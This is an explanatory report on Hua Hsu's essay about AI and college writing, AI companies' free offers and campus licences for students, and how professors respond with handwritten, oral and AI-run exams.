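# Hua Hsu on AI companies' offers to college students and how professors respond

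## Hua Hsu's essay and his teaching at Bard

Hua Hsu is an American writer who teaches literature at Bard College, a small liberal arts college in New York's Hudson Valley, and is a staff writer at *The New Yorker*. Bard lists him as a professor since 2022 and says he previously taught at Vassar College. His memoir *Stay True* won the first Pulitzer Prize for memoir in 2023, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Stay True, by Hua Hsu (Doubleday)*. In the summer of 2025 he published a long essay in *The New Yorker* about what artificial intelligence was doing to college writing, and teachers, bloggers and editors argued about it for months.

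In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could turn an assignment into a passable paper in seconds. This was a problem for the humanities, where much teaching relied on take-home essays. Students write these unsupervised for a grade, and teachers have to trust that the students did the writing. Some professors have since gone back to blue books, the booklets in which US students write exam answers by hand. Others have tried oral exams or built AI into their courses from the start, according to the summary of KQED's radio interview with Hsu, *What A.I. Means for College Writing*. Meanwhile, the companies that make the chatbots were courting the same students.

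*The New Yorker* published the essay online on June 30, 2025 as "What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?" and in print in the July 7 and 14 issue as "The End of the Essay". Steven Krause, who teaches writing at Eastern Michigan University, objected to both headlines in *Hua Hsu's "New Yorker" Essay on AI is a Good Reading Assignment*. He came to the online headline "ready to hate" but finished the essay planning to assign it to his own classes. He reads it as an account of how AI unsettles college, including the essay assignment, and how anxious that makes teachers and students. In his view, Hsu never argues that college writing is ending or has been destroyed. Krause's note for a later course, *Hua Hsu, "The End of the Essay"* (2026), adds that Hsu takes no side for or against AI itself but suggests that higher education needs reform.

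Hsu may well not have written the headline. In *Hua Hsu*, an April 2024 conversation with Olunkwa, he said he had probably not written a headline in fifteen years. The headline still affected the essay's reception. *Large Language Muddle*, a 2025 editorial in the literary magazine n+1, used the online title as its evidence that Hsu thought the contest between human and machine was all but lost.

This account of the essay is based on Hsu's interviews, Bard's notice of the piece, and commentators' quotations and criticisms of it.

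### Alex, Eugene and the art history class

Hsu spent several months talking to college students and also interviewed faculty, including Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia who appears in the part on handwritten exams, and Dan Melzer, who directs first-year writing at the University of California, Davis, and teaches writing as a process. Krause reports that some of the students were plainly cheating, while one used AI much as he would use Google and others studied with it in ways Krause himself tries to teach. Krause's one complaint was that Hsu gave no citations for the studies he mentioned. Hsu told Brian Lehrer, the host of WNYC's *What Students Lose When ChatGPT Writes Their Essays* (2025), that he knew of no firm statistics on how many students use AI, but that everyone he spoke to seemed to use it in some capacity. Interviews like these are good evidence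 of how students reason about the tools, but they can't reliably show how common any one habit is.

The essay opens with two New York University students whom Hsu calls Alex and Eugene. Both were interested in business and accounting, and both used AI for essays, emails and application materials. Alex had once thought of pursuing art, but he decided that his art history class did not interest him and worked out how to have ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, do most of the work. Hsu, a sympathetic observer, guessed in a WNYC interview that the chatbots did "maybe 90%" of it. Alex told him that he had retained very little.

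In *AI and college writing*, a blog post published two days after Hsu's essay, Michael Leddy (2025) picks out a student in the essay who had Claude produce two papers. The papers earned an A-minus and a B-plus, but the student could not tell Hsu the thesis of either one. This is worse for the colleges than for the student, because the grades perhaps described the papers accurately enough but carried no information about the person who handed them in.

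Not all students saw this as dishonest. "It's cheating, but I don't think it's, like, cheating," one said of a friend's AI-written art history essay, in a passage that Longreads quotes; the friend was only getting through his requirements. Hsu told WNYC that the old idea of plagiarism fits badly because there is often no original that the student copied. He still saw "a considerable amount of dishonesty" in the practice, and thought students felt some moral unease, but not enough to stop them. Someone who grew up with Google and the grammar checker Grammarly tends to see a chatbot as a similar tool. Hsu also asked undergraduates how they would feel if a ChatGPT paper got a lower grade than they thought it deserved. Many seemed less attached to their work than he had been at their age, and he said they thought of themselves as something closer to project managers.

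Hsu liked Alex and Eugene, and he did not conclude that students had become lazier. He remembered plenty of his own college work that he had not wanted to do and that had led nowhere. His essay calls students "resourceful" where others might call them "lazy or passive", a description the historian Claire Potter quotes in Public Seminar's *What If Using AI Isn't Cheating* (2025). According to Hsu, part of what has changed is schooling before college. Adults now test children relentlessly, and several students told him they were surprised to find freedom for deep thinking at college, after spending middle and high school getting the marks they needed for admission. Students of eighteen or nineteen find it hard to change their idea of what education is for.

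### What writing is for

For any response to AI, Hsu asks what a student is supposed to get out of the work. If the art history requirement exists to produce a paper, Alex met it with little effort by using a chatbot and lost nothing, but he skipped the requirement if it exists to change how he looks at things.

Hsu heard from quite a few people that colleges could drop requirements altogether, so that nobody who wants to study accounting has to fake an interest in painting. This would remove much of the motive to cheat, but he told WNYC that it would also make college vocational "in a more aggressive way than it already is now", and he called the position somewhat extreme. He thinks the purpose of education is to turn people into adults who understand their place in a community, and that producing a workforce is secondary at best. Students grinding away at a required paper might learn something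 almost by accident, but they lose that chance if they stop trying.

Hsu focuses on writing because, he says, "the way we write shapes our thinking." Bard College's *Hua Hsu in the New Yorker* reproduces the passage, in which he concedes that the fate of the midterm essay may look like a "quaint worry" beside AI's effects on jobs and the environment. But he argues that ordinary people have never depended so much on writing, given their emails, texts, social media posts and customer-service chats, in addition to what they write at work. If composing a sentence is part of how a person works out what they think, then letting AI compose it also hands over some of the thinking. The interviews illustrate this claim but don't test it.

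Hsu also argues, in the passage quoted by Longreads, that AI lets anyone feel like an expert, whereas "risk, doubt, and failure" are what make us human. On the radio, he added the ability to admit that you don't know something to that list, and said that a false sense of mastery gets harder to unlearn with age.

The editors of n+1 found this feeble. They placed Hsu's piece in a genre they called the "AI-and-I essay", in which a worried writer tries a chatbot, is impressed, and falls back on human imperfection as the one thing a machine can't match. "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?" they asked in the essay, which Truthdig also ran in full. Their objection seems right as a reply to a claim about human uniqueness, because chatbots fail too. Hsu himself complained on air that they invent sources. But the educational claim still holds, because it doesn't depend on machines being infallible.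 A student who has never had to find out why her own paragraph doesn't work has missed some practice, whatever a chatbot can do.

Potter's objection is harder to answer. She argues in Public Seminar that teachers say writing is thinking but treat it as a product when they set page lengths and citation styles and grade against a rubric. Only a product, she argues, can have a fake version. She also asks why students should have to act like aspiring writers when most will need to write competently but will never be writers. The A-minus and the B-plus support her argument, because whoever graded those two papers found what the assignment had asked for.

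Sarah, a caller to WNYC, described the same failure among professors. She had gone back to college for a second degree and did all her own work until she realized near the end that many of her professors were grading with AI. The software had marked a deliberate juxtaposition in one of her papers as a disjointed phrase. Hsu asked whether her frustration came from discovering that the assignment had been busywork all along. By his own standard it had been, because a teacher who has a chatbot read a paper gives up on the purpose of the exercise as surely as a student who has one write it.

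### Satellite navigation and the London cab drivers

The most disputed passage in the essay compares AI to satellite navigation, which has worn away our sense of where we are. Hsu found that people over forty tended to make this comparison. He cites London's cab drivers, who train for years to memorize the city's streets, which they call learning "the knowledge". The drivers developed an unusually large posterior hippocampus, a part of the brain that matters for long-term memory and spatial awareness. But most people, he writes, would probably choose the faster journey over the better memory. This raises the question of what is worth keeping and what we are comfortable handing over for efficiency. He then asks readers to consider that AI might speed up learning, and that students today are simply "arriving at their destinations faster".

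Leddy replied that when a student has AI generate an outline or an essay, "it's accelerating the creation of a product to turn in for a grade." His example was the student with two good grades and no thesis. He borrowed a comparison from the writer Ted Chiang, who likens using ChatGPT for coursework to taking a forklift into the weight room, which lifts the weights but makes nobody stronger.

Leddy has the better argument here. A cab passenger pays to reach the station, and gets there whether the driver remembers the route or reads it off a screen. The driver's enlarged hippocampus is a by-product. The fee for a literature course pays for a change in how the student thinks, and the paper is mainly evidence that this change has happened. The comparison works only if the finished paper is the goal, a view of writing that Hsu argues against elsewhere. He did pose the idea as a question, though,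 and a week later he said on the radio that AI was short-circuiting something innate to college.

Leddy's reply doesn't cover some uses of AI. In *A college student's perspective on using AI in class*, Maximilian Milovidov (2026) describes attending a reading of Hsu's essay at Columbia University in the fall of 2025. People laughed when he said in the discussion that his own writing course required AI. Students in the course brought their own ideas and drafts, asked a chatbot for criticism, and had to explain which suggestions they accepted and which they rejected. His professor's rule was to treat the chatbot like a friend, whom you might ask for feedback on a paper but wouldn't make write it. Milovidov found some of the chatbot's versions so bland that he grew "weirdly proud" of his own messy paragraphs. He is one enthusiastic student in a course built around the problem, but he did the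 lifting, in Chiang's terms, because he wrote his drafts before consulting the chatbot.

### A small college

Hsu's classroom is a good place to ask students for honest work. The average class has 15 students in the first two years and 11 after that, according to Bard College's *Undergraduate Courses*, and Bard has no graduate teaching assistants to do the grading. Hsu describes the teaching as a back-and-forth in which difficult conversations are possible. In the essay, he says that a Bard student is more likely to turn in a big paper a year late, as one recently did, than to take a "dishonorable shortcut". Krause quotes this line and notes that Hsu knows it may not hold at less elite institutions.

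Hsu's advice to his students at Bard is consistent with his view of writing. He tells them that this is the last time in their lives when someone will have to read what they write, so they might as well say what they actually think. This gives them a reason to do the work themselves other than the risk of being caught and punished, because handing in a chatbot's opinions would waste a rare chance to be read. He was saying similar things before the essay. In the 2024 conversation with Olunkwa, he wanted to get past the ready-made frameworks that students bring to class. Since 2007 he has told students that one point of college is being able to explain why you think something "sucks".

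Hsu doubts that this carries over to a lecture of 500 to 700 students, where he imagines that "a lot of these nuances can get lost", though he added that he doesn't teach such courses. At twenty minutes a paper, a teacher would need five hours to read the papers from a class of 15 and two hundred hours for a lecture of 600, before discussing any drafts. A teacher who has heard a student argue every week also has some idea of how that student's paper should sound, but nobody can know 600 students that well. A large lecture can still inspire a student, even if the lecturer never finds out what that student thinks. Hsu decided to become a professor while sitting in one with about 300 other students, learning about the internment of Japanese Americans.

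It is hard to say how much of Bard's honesty comes from its small classes. Students who choose a seminar college may already care more about the work, and a college that accepts a paper a year late removes a common reason to cheat, the deadline. Hsu gives an impression of his students, not a measured rate of cheating. He also sees limits to what teachers anywhere can do. They can rethink the classroom, he writes in a passage that Public Seminar quotes, "but there is only so much we control."

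Hsu told WNYC that the panic over students was justified to some degree, but that any moral panic should be about the use of AI in general. He thought reorganizing society around reliance on these tools was "quite dangerous" and a far bigger problem than anything at school. Colleges were part of this change. He said they had been trying to legislate the products away a year earlier, and now many were embracing partnerships with the companies that sold them, in the same year that OpenAI offered students its paid version of ChatGPT for free. He thought this put students in a strange position.

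## How AI companies win students

From March 31 to May 31, 2025, college students in the United States and Canada could claim two free months of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, which normally cost $20 a month. OpenAI promoted the offer as help with final exams. Kate Rouch, the company's marketing chief, called this "our first scaled marketing campaign", according to The Malketeer's *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT Plus Free to Students in Exam-Season Blitz*. The campaign also showed ChatGPT helping with job hunting, schedules and fitness plans, so OpenAI evidently wanted students to use it outside class too.

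### Two free months before finals

Signing up took little effort. SheerID, an identity-verification service, confirmed that the student was enrolled. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving away ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to students* (2025), SheerID first checked trusted databases such as the registrar's records. If it found nothing there, the student logged in through the school's own system, and if that failed, they uploaded documents for a manual review. The Daily Texan (2025), the student newspaper at the University of Texas, reported that the wait was usually about five seconds. Students who already paid for Plus got two months added to their subscriptions.

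ChatGPT already had a free version, so the offer gave students only what Plus added. Thurrott's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Plus Free for College Students* (2025) lists higher limits on messages and file uploads, a preview of the new GPT-4.5 model, and voice conversations with video and screen sharing. Plus also included Deep Research, which gathers material from many sources and writes a report on it. This was probably the most tempting feature for a student with a term paper due, because it did both the reading and the writing.

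The two free months saved a student $40. Most promotions for ChatGPT Plus then renew at the standard monthly price unless the subscriber cancels, according to OpenAI. A student who then stayed for a year would pay $240, equal to the free months of six students at list prices. This is only a rough guide to whether the offer made money, since it ignores the cost of running the service and the students who would have bought Plus anyway.

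VentureBeat compared the contest for students to the browser wars of the 1990s, when software companies gave browsers away to win users early. Graduates who like a chatbot may ask for it at work, where an employer buys many subscriptions at once. OpenAI said that more than a third of Americans aged 18 to 24 already used ChatGPT, and that about a quarter of their queries were about academic work. Engadget's *OpenAI's $20 ChatGPT Plus is now free for college students* quotes OpenAI calling the offer "an experimental consumer program" that it might or might not extend.

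Odette Saenz, a mathematics student at Texas, told The Daily Texan that the marketing was "spot on" because finals were close. She doubted ChatGPT would help her learn her coursework in the long run. Several writing professors there had used their syllabi to ban AI-generated text, but the offer went directly to their students.

### Claude for Education

Anthropic announced its own product for colleges a day before OpenAI announced the free months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) describes a "Learning mode" in which Claude replies to a student's question with questions such as "What evidence supports your conclusion?" Daniela Amodei, who leads the company with her brother Dario, told Fortune (2025) that "Claude will not just write an essay for you."

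Learning mode, which asks students guiding questions, is a more attractive promise to a teacher than two months of extra computing power. But it is one feature of Claude, and the same announcement says that students can use Claude for Education to "draft literature reviews with proper citations". One of the students in Hsu's essay had Claude write two whole papers. The questions help students who want guidance, but those who just wanted a finished paper could get ChatGPT Plus free that same week.

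Anthropic started with Northeastern University, the London School of Economics, and Champlain College. The Northeastern agreement covered 50,000 students and staff on 13 campuses. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic started small on purpose so that both sides could learn. The company also recruited students directly as "Campus Ambassadors", who would work with its staff to launch projects at their own colleges.

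### Who pays and who decides

The three agreements are campus licences, in which a college provides an AI product to its students and staff. The college usually pays, at what Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* calls "discounted rates". Administrators choose the product for everyone and can also bargain over privacy. SJSU, the California State University campus in San José, tells its students that OpenAI may not train its models on their chats. With a student offer, the company bears the cost at first, the student pays later if at all, and the student alone decides whether to sign up.

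California State University, a public system of 22 campuses and about 470,000 students, has OpenAI's largest contract in higher education. It signed without taking competing bids and announced the deal in February 2025. LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reports, based on public records, that the system paid roughly $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025, then $15 million for 500,000 users over the following year. In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year for up to 675,000 users, with an option to cancel annually.

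That comes to about $19 per user per year, less than one month of ChatGPT Plus. The University of California, Davis, which buys the same education version only for faculty and staff, pays $144 a year for each licence, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. But only about 47% of Cal State's students and staff had activated their accounts, Torres (2026) reports in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*. If that share holds, the system will pay around $52 a year for each activated account, still well below UC Davis' price per licence.

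Many of the objections were about budget cuts and the quality of education rather than the unit price. The system faced $144 million in budget cuts when it renewed, according to Local News Matters (2026), and faculty had petitioned against a product they described as "not designed, trained, or optimized for education". More than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed by March 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo's *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (2026). Martha Kenney, a San Francisco State professor who co-wrote the petition, said that a chatbot letting students take shortcuts was "cheating our students out of an education".

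The way the system made the decision also caused resentment. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) quotes a December 2024 planning document, obtained by NPR, that called the partnership "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* reports that the announcement shocked an officer of the statewide student association, who told CalMatters she would have expected the chancellor's office to meet with the association. Cal State says, however, that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff unanimously recommended the renewal.

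### The strange position

Hsu told WNYC that colleges' sudden turn from restricting AI to partnering with AI companies put students in a strange position. He added that institutions were pushing AI products even though the products "don't seem to be as good as they claim".

A Cal State student could receive a ChatGPT account from the chancellor's office and break the rules by using it in their next class. In the system's fall 2025 survey, about 40% of the faculty who responded discouraged or forbade AI in their classes, and 25% encouraged or required it, according to California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026). In February 2026, the student association complained that professors' conflicting policies created "confusion, fear, and mistrust".

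A college can license a product and still ban it in some settings. Colleges already provide calculators and libraries that some exams forbid, and this seems normal because the rules are clear. Cal State bought the product first. When it renewed in May 2026, more than a year into the contract, it promised "clear, consistent and student-centered guidance on AI use", but a spokesperson had no further details. Hsu's complaint is fair as a criticism of buying the product before providing clear guidance, regardless of the product's merits.

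### The companies' case

OpenAI's main argument is that students will need AI at work and should learn to use it well. When the company announced the 2025 offer, Leah Belsky, its vice president of education, said that AI literacy took more than demonstrations. Students also needed room to try the tools, learn from one another and ask their own questions, she said in a statement printed by VentureBeat. A year later she told NPR that OpenAI shared a responsibility to "help students use these tools well".

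Belsky is right that people learn a tool by using it, but a free subscription supplies only the tool. Milovidov's writing course at Columbia came closer to what Belsky describes, because students had to defend each chatbot suggestion they accepted and a teacher was there to question them. AI literacy also doesn't explain why the free months came just before finals, when students have the least time to experiment and the most work to hand in.

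Raghav Gupta, OpenAI's head of education for India and the Asia-Pacific region, said in The Straits Times' *AI a personal tutor, not shortcut to a grade* (2026) that "learning takes friction, it takes effort." Hsu would probably agree. Gupta held students responsible for using ChatGPT as a tutor, though he also said that OpenAI was adding features to preserve the friction. Asking nineteen-year-olds to resist the easiest use of ChatGPT is a weak safeguard when OpenAI advertises it to them during exam season.

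The fairness argument is stronger, and both college staff and the companies make it. Zach Justus, who directs faculty development at Chico State, says that without a licence "you're just systematically advantaging students with more financial resources". Sejal Daterao, a master's student at Long Beach, told NPR that she would struggle to pay for a premium subscription. Justus and a colleague also argue that students' and staff's data would be less secure without the licence. These are good reasons for a college to prefer a licence to private accounts, provided that students use it.

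### Do offers change what students do?

In the fall 2025 survey, 84% of Cal State students said they used ChatGPT. Only about a quarter of those used the version the university had paid for, Michigan Public reports, and the vast majority used the free one. The 80,626 students who responded were volunteers and may not resemble the rest, but the gap is large. Many students evidently already used ChatGPT and saw no reason to change accounts.

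*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in a survey at a university that ran its own chatbot. Among the 116 respondents who had used both that chatbot and ChatGPT, 19% used ChatGPT several times a day and another 28% several times a week. They most commonly used the university's chatbot only several times a month. If habits are this hard to change, a company has good reason to reach students early, and a college that later offers a safer product may find that few of them switch.

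An experiment shows how readily students use a chatbot when someone gives them access to it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Among those who had permission to use AI and a ChatGPT account already open on the screen, about 70% used AI. Almost nobody did in the group told not to. Of the students with permission, 56% asked ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29% had it draft text.

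That comparison is between an open invitation and a ban. A student offer changes much less, because the free version of ChatGPT is available before and after it, and a professor's rules stay the same. None of these studies compares students who took a free subscription with similar students who didn't. The 2025 offer may have led to more AI-written papers that May, or it may mostly have given better tools to people who were already using ChatGPT to write papers.

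### The offers of 2026

OpenAI repeated its student offer in 2026, on terms set out in *ChatGPT Back to School offer for students* (2026). Google gave students a free year of its AI Pro plan in August 2025, as Leckrone (2025) reported in *Google Makes Its Most Powerful AI Tools Free*, and did so again in 2026, as Shen (2026) announced in *Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us*.

| | OpenAI, spring 2025 | OpenAI, fall 2026 | Google, fall 2026 |
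|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | ChatGPT Plus | ChatGPT Plus | Google AI Pro |
| Free period | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Students | US and Canada | US | US |
| Last day to claim | May 31, 2025 | October 31, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
| Value at the monthly price | $40 | $80 | about $240 |
| Monthly price afterwards | $20 | $20 | $19.99 |

Google's plan puts its chatbot, Gemini, in Gmail and in Google Docs, where many students write their papers. Students in more than 140 other markets can get a free year of a smaller plan. OpenAI says it has added a second offer for students in the United States and Canada, $100 in credits for its coding tool Codex.

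Both companies still check enrolment through SheerID and require a payment method from new subscribers before the free period starts. Google won't apply its offer to a school-issued account, and OpenAI lets students use any email address, so neither arrangement gives a college any control.

OpenAI and Google have different rules on cancelling. A student who cancels OpenAI's offer in the first month loses the other three, so getting all four months without paying means remembering to cancel during the last one. Google is more lenient, and says that a membership "may remain active" until the end of the year after an early cancellation. But its plan includes 5 terabytes of storage, and under the offer terms from Google (2026), anyone who leaves with more files than the free allowance can't store anything new until they delete some or buy a plan. After a year of saving lecture notes and videos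 there, some students will find it easier to pay than to delete files.

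## Supervised writing and oral exams

Some of the professors Hsu interviewed were going back to blue books, Krause reports. One of them, Siva Vaidhyanathan, told Hsu, "Maybe we go all the way back to 450 B.C." Going back that far suggests oral exams rather than blue books. Socrates, who was a young man in Athens at the time, became famous for questioning people face to face and wrote nothing down. A teacher who wants to grade only supervised work can have students write in class or give them oral exams.

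In *How ChatGPT changed my plans for the fall*, Corey Robin, who teaches political theory, explains why he gave up take-home essays in the summer of 2023. He had assumed that anyone who could get a good paper out of ChatGPT must already know how to write one. Then he had his daughter try the chatbot on take-home questions from his courses. Its first answers were smooth but lacked a clear thesis and got basic facts about the books wrong, so he would have given them a C or lower. When she refined her prompts, the essays became excellent. Robin realized that a student only has to recognize good work to get it from a chatbot, and that even students who can't write a thesis statement can spot one in someone else's paper. He had never given an in-class test in nearly thirty years of teaching, but he now planned in-class midterms and finals.

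The change made Robin sad. He thought the value of a paper lay in the revisions and the conversations about drafts, and he doubted that anything could replace them. Jason Mittell, another longtime professor, asked in the comments why Robin would take essays away from honest students, who learn more from them, just to make cheating harder. One reader replied that honest students get discouraged when classmates get good grades for a chatbot's work. Mittell's position makes sense if a teacher cares only about learning, and he said assessing students wasn't among his top ten jobs. But colleges put grades on transcripts, and people who read transcripts assume that someone checked who did the work.

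### Blue books

In a typical blue-book exam, students see the question for the first time in the room. They write by hand under a time limit, without notes or devices, in booklets that cost 23 cents apiece, according to Entrepreneur's *College Professors Are Turning to an Old-School Product From a Family-Owned Business*. One of Robin's readers suggested a variation in which professors give out the question a day early, let students discuss it with AI, and have them write the essay in class from memory.

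With proper supervision, a teacher knows that the student wrote the sentences but not how the student prepared. Genovese (2026) points out in *The Cures for AI Are Killing Us* that students can have AI summarize the readings and outline the main points. Still, a student who memorizes a chatbot's summary has learned the summary, while Hsu's student with the A-minus and the B-plus couldn't claim to have learned even that much from either paper.

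Supervision also protects students from false accusations of using AI. Jennifer Sessions, a historian at the University of Virginia, went back to blue books after ten years without them. She told the student newspaper that many students worried about such accusations, and that writing in person avoids them.

Blue-book sales have risen sharply. The Cavalier Daily's *Blue books return in an effort to combat AI usage* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that sales rose more than 30% at Texas A&M and 50% at the University of Florida in the 2024–25 academic year, and 80% at Berkeley over two years. The University of Virginia's bookstore sold about 27% more in the year to April 2026 than in the year before. Nationally, sales more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to market data that PCMag (2025) cites.

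Blue book sales had collapsed in 2020, when classes moved online. Roaring Spring Paper Products, which makes most blue books, told WPSU (2025) that its sales had not yet returned to pre-pandemic levels. At a bookstore across the street from Penn State, sales rose almost 75% between 2022 and 2023 and then levelled off. Some of that growth probably came from the return to classrooms, and sales figures don't show what share of courses now use the booklets.

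Some colleges require supervised work. The University of Chicago's law school requires in-class exams from the fall of 2026 and bans laptops and phones for first-year students, according to TechSpot's *UChicago Law bans laptops and phones for first-year students*. University of Chicago Law School's *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026) explains that the school also has licences with leading AI companies because it expects its graduates to use the tools in legal practice. Gable's *The Value of the Humanities Is the Human* reports that Chicago's undergraduate core courses also have technology bans, and that the whole university has access to Claude. The school or the core program sets these bans, so students don't have to learn each professor's policy, as Cal State students do.

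The booklets are cheap, but the exams take up class time that could be used for teaching, and someone has to decipher the handwriting afterwards. A student in The Point's *Edu Ex Machina* recalls teaching assistants who "mournfully watched us etch out chicken scratch." Many students have hardly written by hand since childhood.

Disability is a harder problem. Sarofian-Butin (2025), in *Return of handwritten essays is a hopeless response to ChatGPT*, writes that 10% of college students have a learning disability and that the stress of timed exams impairs the performance of another 10% to 35%. A college can give these students extra time or a keyboard, but then it needs another room and another supervisor. A student who types while everyone else writes by hand also reveals a private need for accommodation.

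Computers that block the internet and other programs solve the handwriting problem for all students. In the comments under Sarofian-Butin's article, one academic thought it would be very difficult to provide enough of them for courses of 200 to 300 students. Another, at a British university, replied that their university already examined hundreds of students that way. Some students would still need extra time, but they could use the same equipment as everyone else.

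### Long arguments and short exams

Krause calls blue books "a bad idea" and refers readers to Elizabeth Wardle, who teaches writing at Miami University in Ohio. Wardle argues in *Writing has changed. It's time higher ed got the support to change* that public universities are raising minimum class sizes as legislators cut their funding, so they have too many students and too few teachers for widespread blue-book essays. She also says that handwritten exams don't prepare students for the writing they will do at work. Above all, students who can't plan, research or revise miss much of what writing teaches.

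The point about class sizes applies to any essay that a teacher reads with care, whether students write it at home or in class. The point about work is weaker than it looks, since an exercise doesn't have to resemble the work it prepares students for. In Chiang's weight room comparison, lifting weights is useful even to people who never lift barbells at their jobs. But Wardle is right about revision. A student with fifty minutes has to defend the first idea that comes to mind, and doesn't have days to reconsider it and discover that it was wrong.

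Sarofian-Butin, who teaches education at Merrimack College in Massachusetts, says professors who return to blue books are like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks the exams test how well students reproduce what a professor told them, and that AI has made this kind of education obsolete. One reader objected that deadlines and presentations are stressful too, as is "anything worth doing". Another argued that teachers should secure their assessments now and work on something better later. That order is reasonable for a professor with grades due in December, provided the temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent.

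Genovese fears that professors' efforts to keep AI out of their courses will harm even students who never use chatbots. He imagines an English department choosing graduate students in 2030. The applicants wrote their own samples, but the arguments falter after a few pages and the ideas jump around, because their professors had replaced long papers with short handwritten exercises and journals.

This is a prediction about future applicants, but the student in The Point describes something like the early stages. Her courses replaced papers with quizzes and timed essays, and she never had to develop a thought for more than a couple of hours. She noticed her arguments getting shallower and found that she could get away with lapses in reasoning. This is only one student's account, but students seem unlikely to learn to sustain a twenty-page argument by writing for half an hour at a time.

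Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, defends blue books and oral exams, an approach he calls "medieval." According to The Point, he observes that papers are a fairly recent addition to university teaching and asks why they should have priority when the real concern is thought. He is right that people learned to think at universities before the term paper. But the older model depended on a lot of conversation between teachers and students, which a large lecture course with a blue-book exam lacks.

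Genovese's objection applies mainly to students who would have written the paper themselves. A student like Alex, who had chatbots do most of the work, would get more practice from an hour of writing by hand than from a take-home paper. Teachers have to guess how many students are in each group. Jennifer Lawless, who chairs Virginia's politics department, told The Cavalier Daily that traditional essays are easier to assign in small seminars, where students can revise over the semester. Assigning long papers in seminars and using blue books in lectures seems sensible, but it gives the most practice in sustained writing to students whose colleges can afford seminars.

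### An oral defense at Cornell

An oral exam tests a student's reasoning without requiring handwriting, and the examiner can ask another question when an answer sounds memorized. *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) describes what Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell, calls an "oral defense," which he introduced in fall 2025. Several times a semester, his students hand in written problem sets and then sign up for twenty minutes of questions about them. Only the conversation counts towards the grade. A student can still have a chatbot solve the problems, but must understand the solutions well enough to explain them.

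The class has 70 students, so each round takes about 23 hours of examining. Schaffer shares this work with his teaching assistants, who no longer grade the written problem sets, so much of the time replaces marking. Several students told Gecker they were nervous at first but came to prefer the oral exam. Olivia Piserchia said it kept her from feeling lost in a large class, and that admitting aloud she didn't know something made her realize she should study it. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from a few students willing to talk to a reporter and don't show that the whole class learned more.

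Emily Hammer, who teaches Middle Eastern languages and cultures at the University of Pennsylvania, pairs oral exams with written papers in her seminars. She forbids AI in the papers and tells students that she can't enforce the ban, but that defending a paper they didn't write will probably be very stressful. In *Don't Kill the Take-Home Paper*, Harvard student Isayan (2026) argues for keeping the assignment and sees a similar role for oral exams if AI gets better at original academic work. Combining the two also addresses Genovese's concern, because students still have weeks to develop an argument.

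### Three hours or 125

If each oral exam takes fifteen minutes, a Bard professor could examine a typical class of 12 in three hours. A professor teaching a 500-student lecture alone would need 125 hours for one round of exams, which is more than three full working weeks without breaks.

| Exam | Students | Minutes each | Hours of examining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small seminar (illustration) | 12 | 15 | 3 |
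| Mock interviews in another Cornell engineering course | 180 | 4 | 12 |
| Schaffer's oral defense, one round | 70 | 20 | about 23 |
| Large lecture (illustration) | 500 | 15 | 125 |

Reading 500 essays at twenty minutes each would take about 167 hours, so replacing a graded essay with an oral exam could save time. Reading the essays and also holding oral exams to check them would bring the total to roughly 290 hours. Seminar teachers therefore have time for both, while teachers of large courses usually have to choose one. The four-minute interviews at Cornell are a compromise, long enough to identify a student who knows nothing about the subject but too short to explore a long argument.

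Ten assistants could divide the 125 hours into twelve and a half each, but the students would then face ten different examiners. Research reviewed in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) suggests that oral grades become more reliable when examiners share a rubric and agree on criteria beforehand. Bias is harder to remove, because an oral examiner sees the student and hears their accent, while a teacher grading blue books can hide the names. Written exams have inconsistencies too. A commenter under Sarofian-Butin's article, remembering a thousand handwritten scripts, thought the lucky students were those marked first, when the marker was fresh, and those marked last, when the marker gave generous grades to get finished.

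Anxiety about oral exams matters in classes of any size. Carolyn Aslan, who trains Cornell instructors to give them, recommends explaining the format in advance and starting with easy questions. She has also found that quiet students sometimes open up one on one. Opening up is easier in a Bard seminar, where the student has argued with the examiner all semester, than in a lecture course, where the two may never have spoken.

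### The AI examiner at NYU

Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University's business school, found that students in his AI product management course handed in thoughtful project reports but often couldn't explain a single decision in them. He and Konstantinos Rizakos built an AI examiner and used it to give the final exam to 36 students in the fall of 2025 and 37 the following spring.

Students log in from home at any time during a nine-day window and record themselves on a webcam. The AI checks their identity, asks about their project and then about a business case from the course, and adapts its questions to their answers. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the fall and 30 in the spring. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 score the transcript separately on a 20-point scale, then read one another's reasoning and revise their scores. Claude combines the results into a grade.

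Grading cost $0.29 per exam in the first semester and an estimated $0.96 in the second. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice service. Without it, a thirty-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that examining 1,000 students this way would cost $3,400, compared with $25,000 for two human examiners at $25 an hour. Writing a new exam took them four to eight hours.

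In the first version, nearly a third of the AI's turns with questions contained several at once. When told to pick one of eight cases at random, it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams, so early students could have tipped off later ones. Its voice was cloned from a professor's conference speech, and students found it aggressive. One wrote, "Make it less mean." For the spring, the designers used ordinary code to pick the case, cut multiple questions to 11% of turns with questions, and chose a calmer voice.

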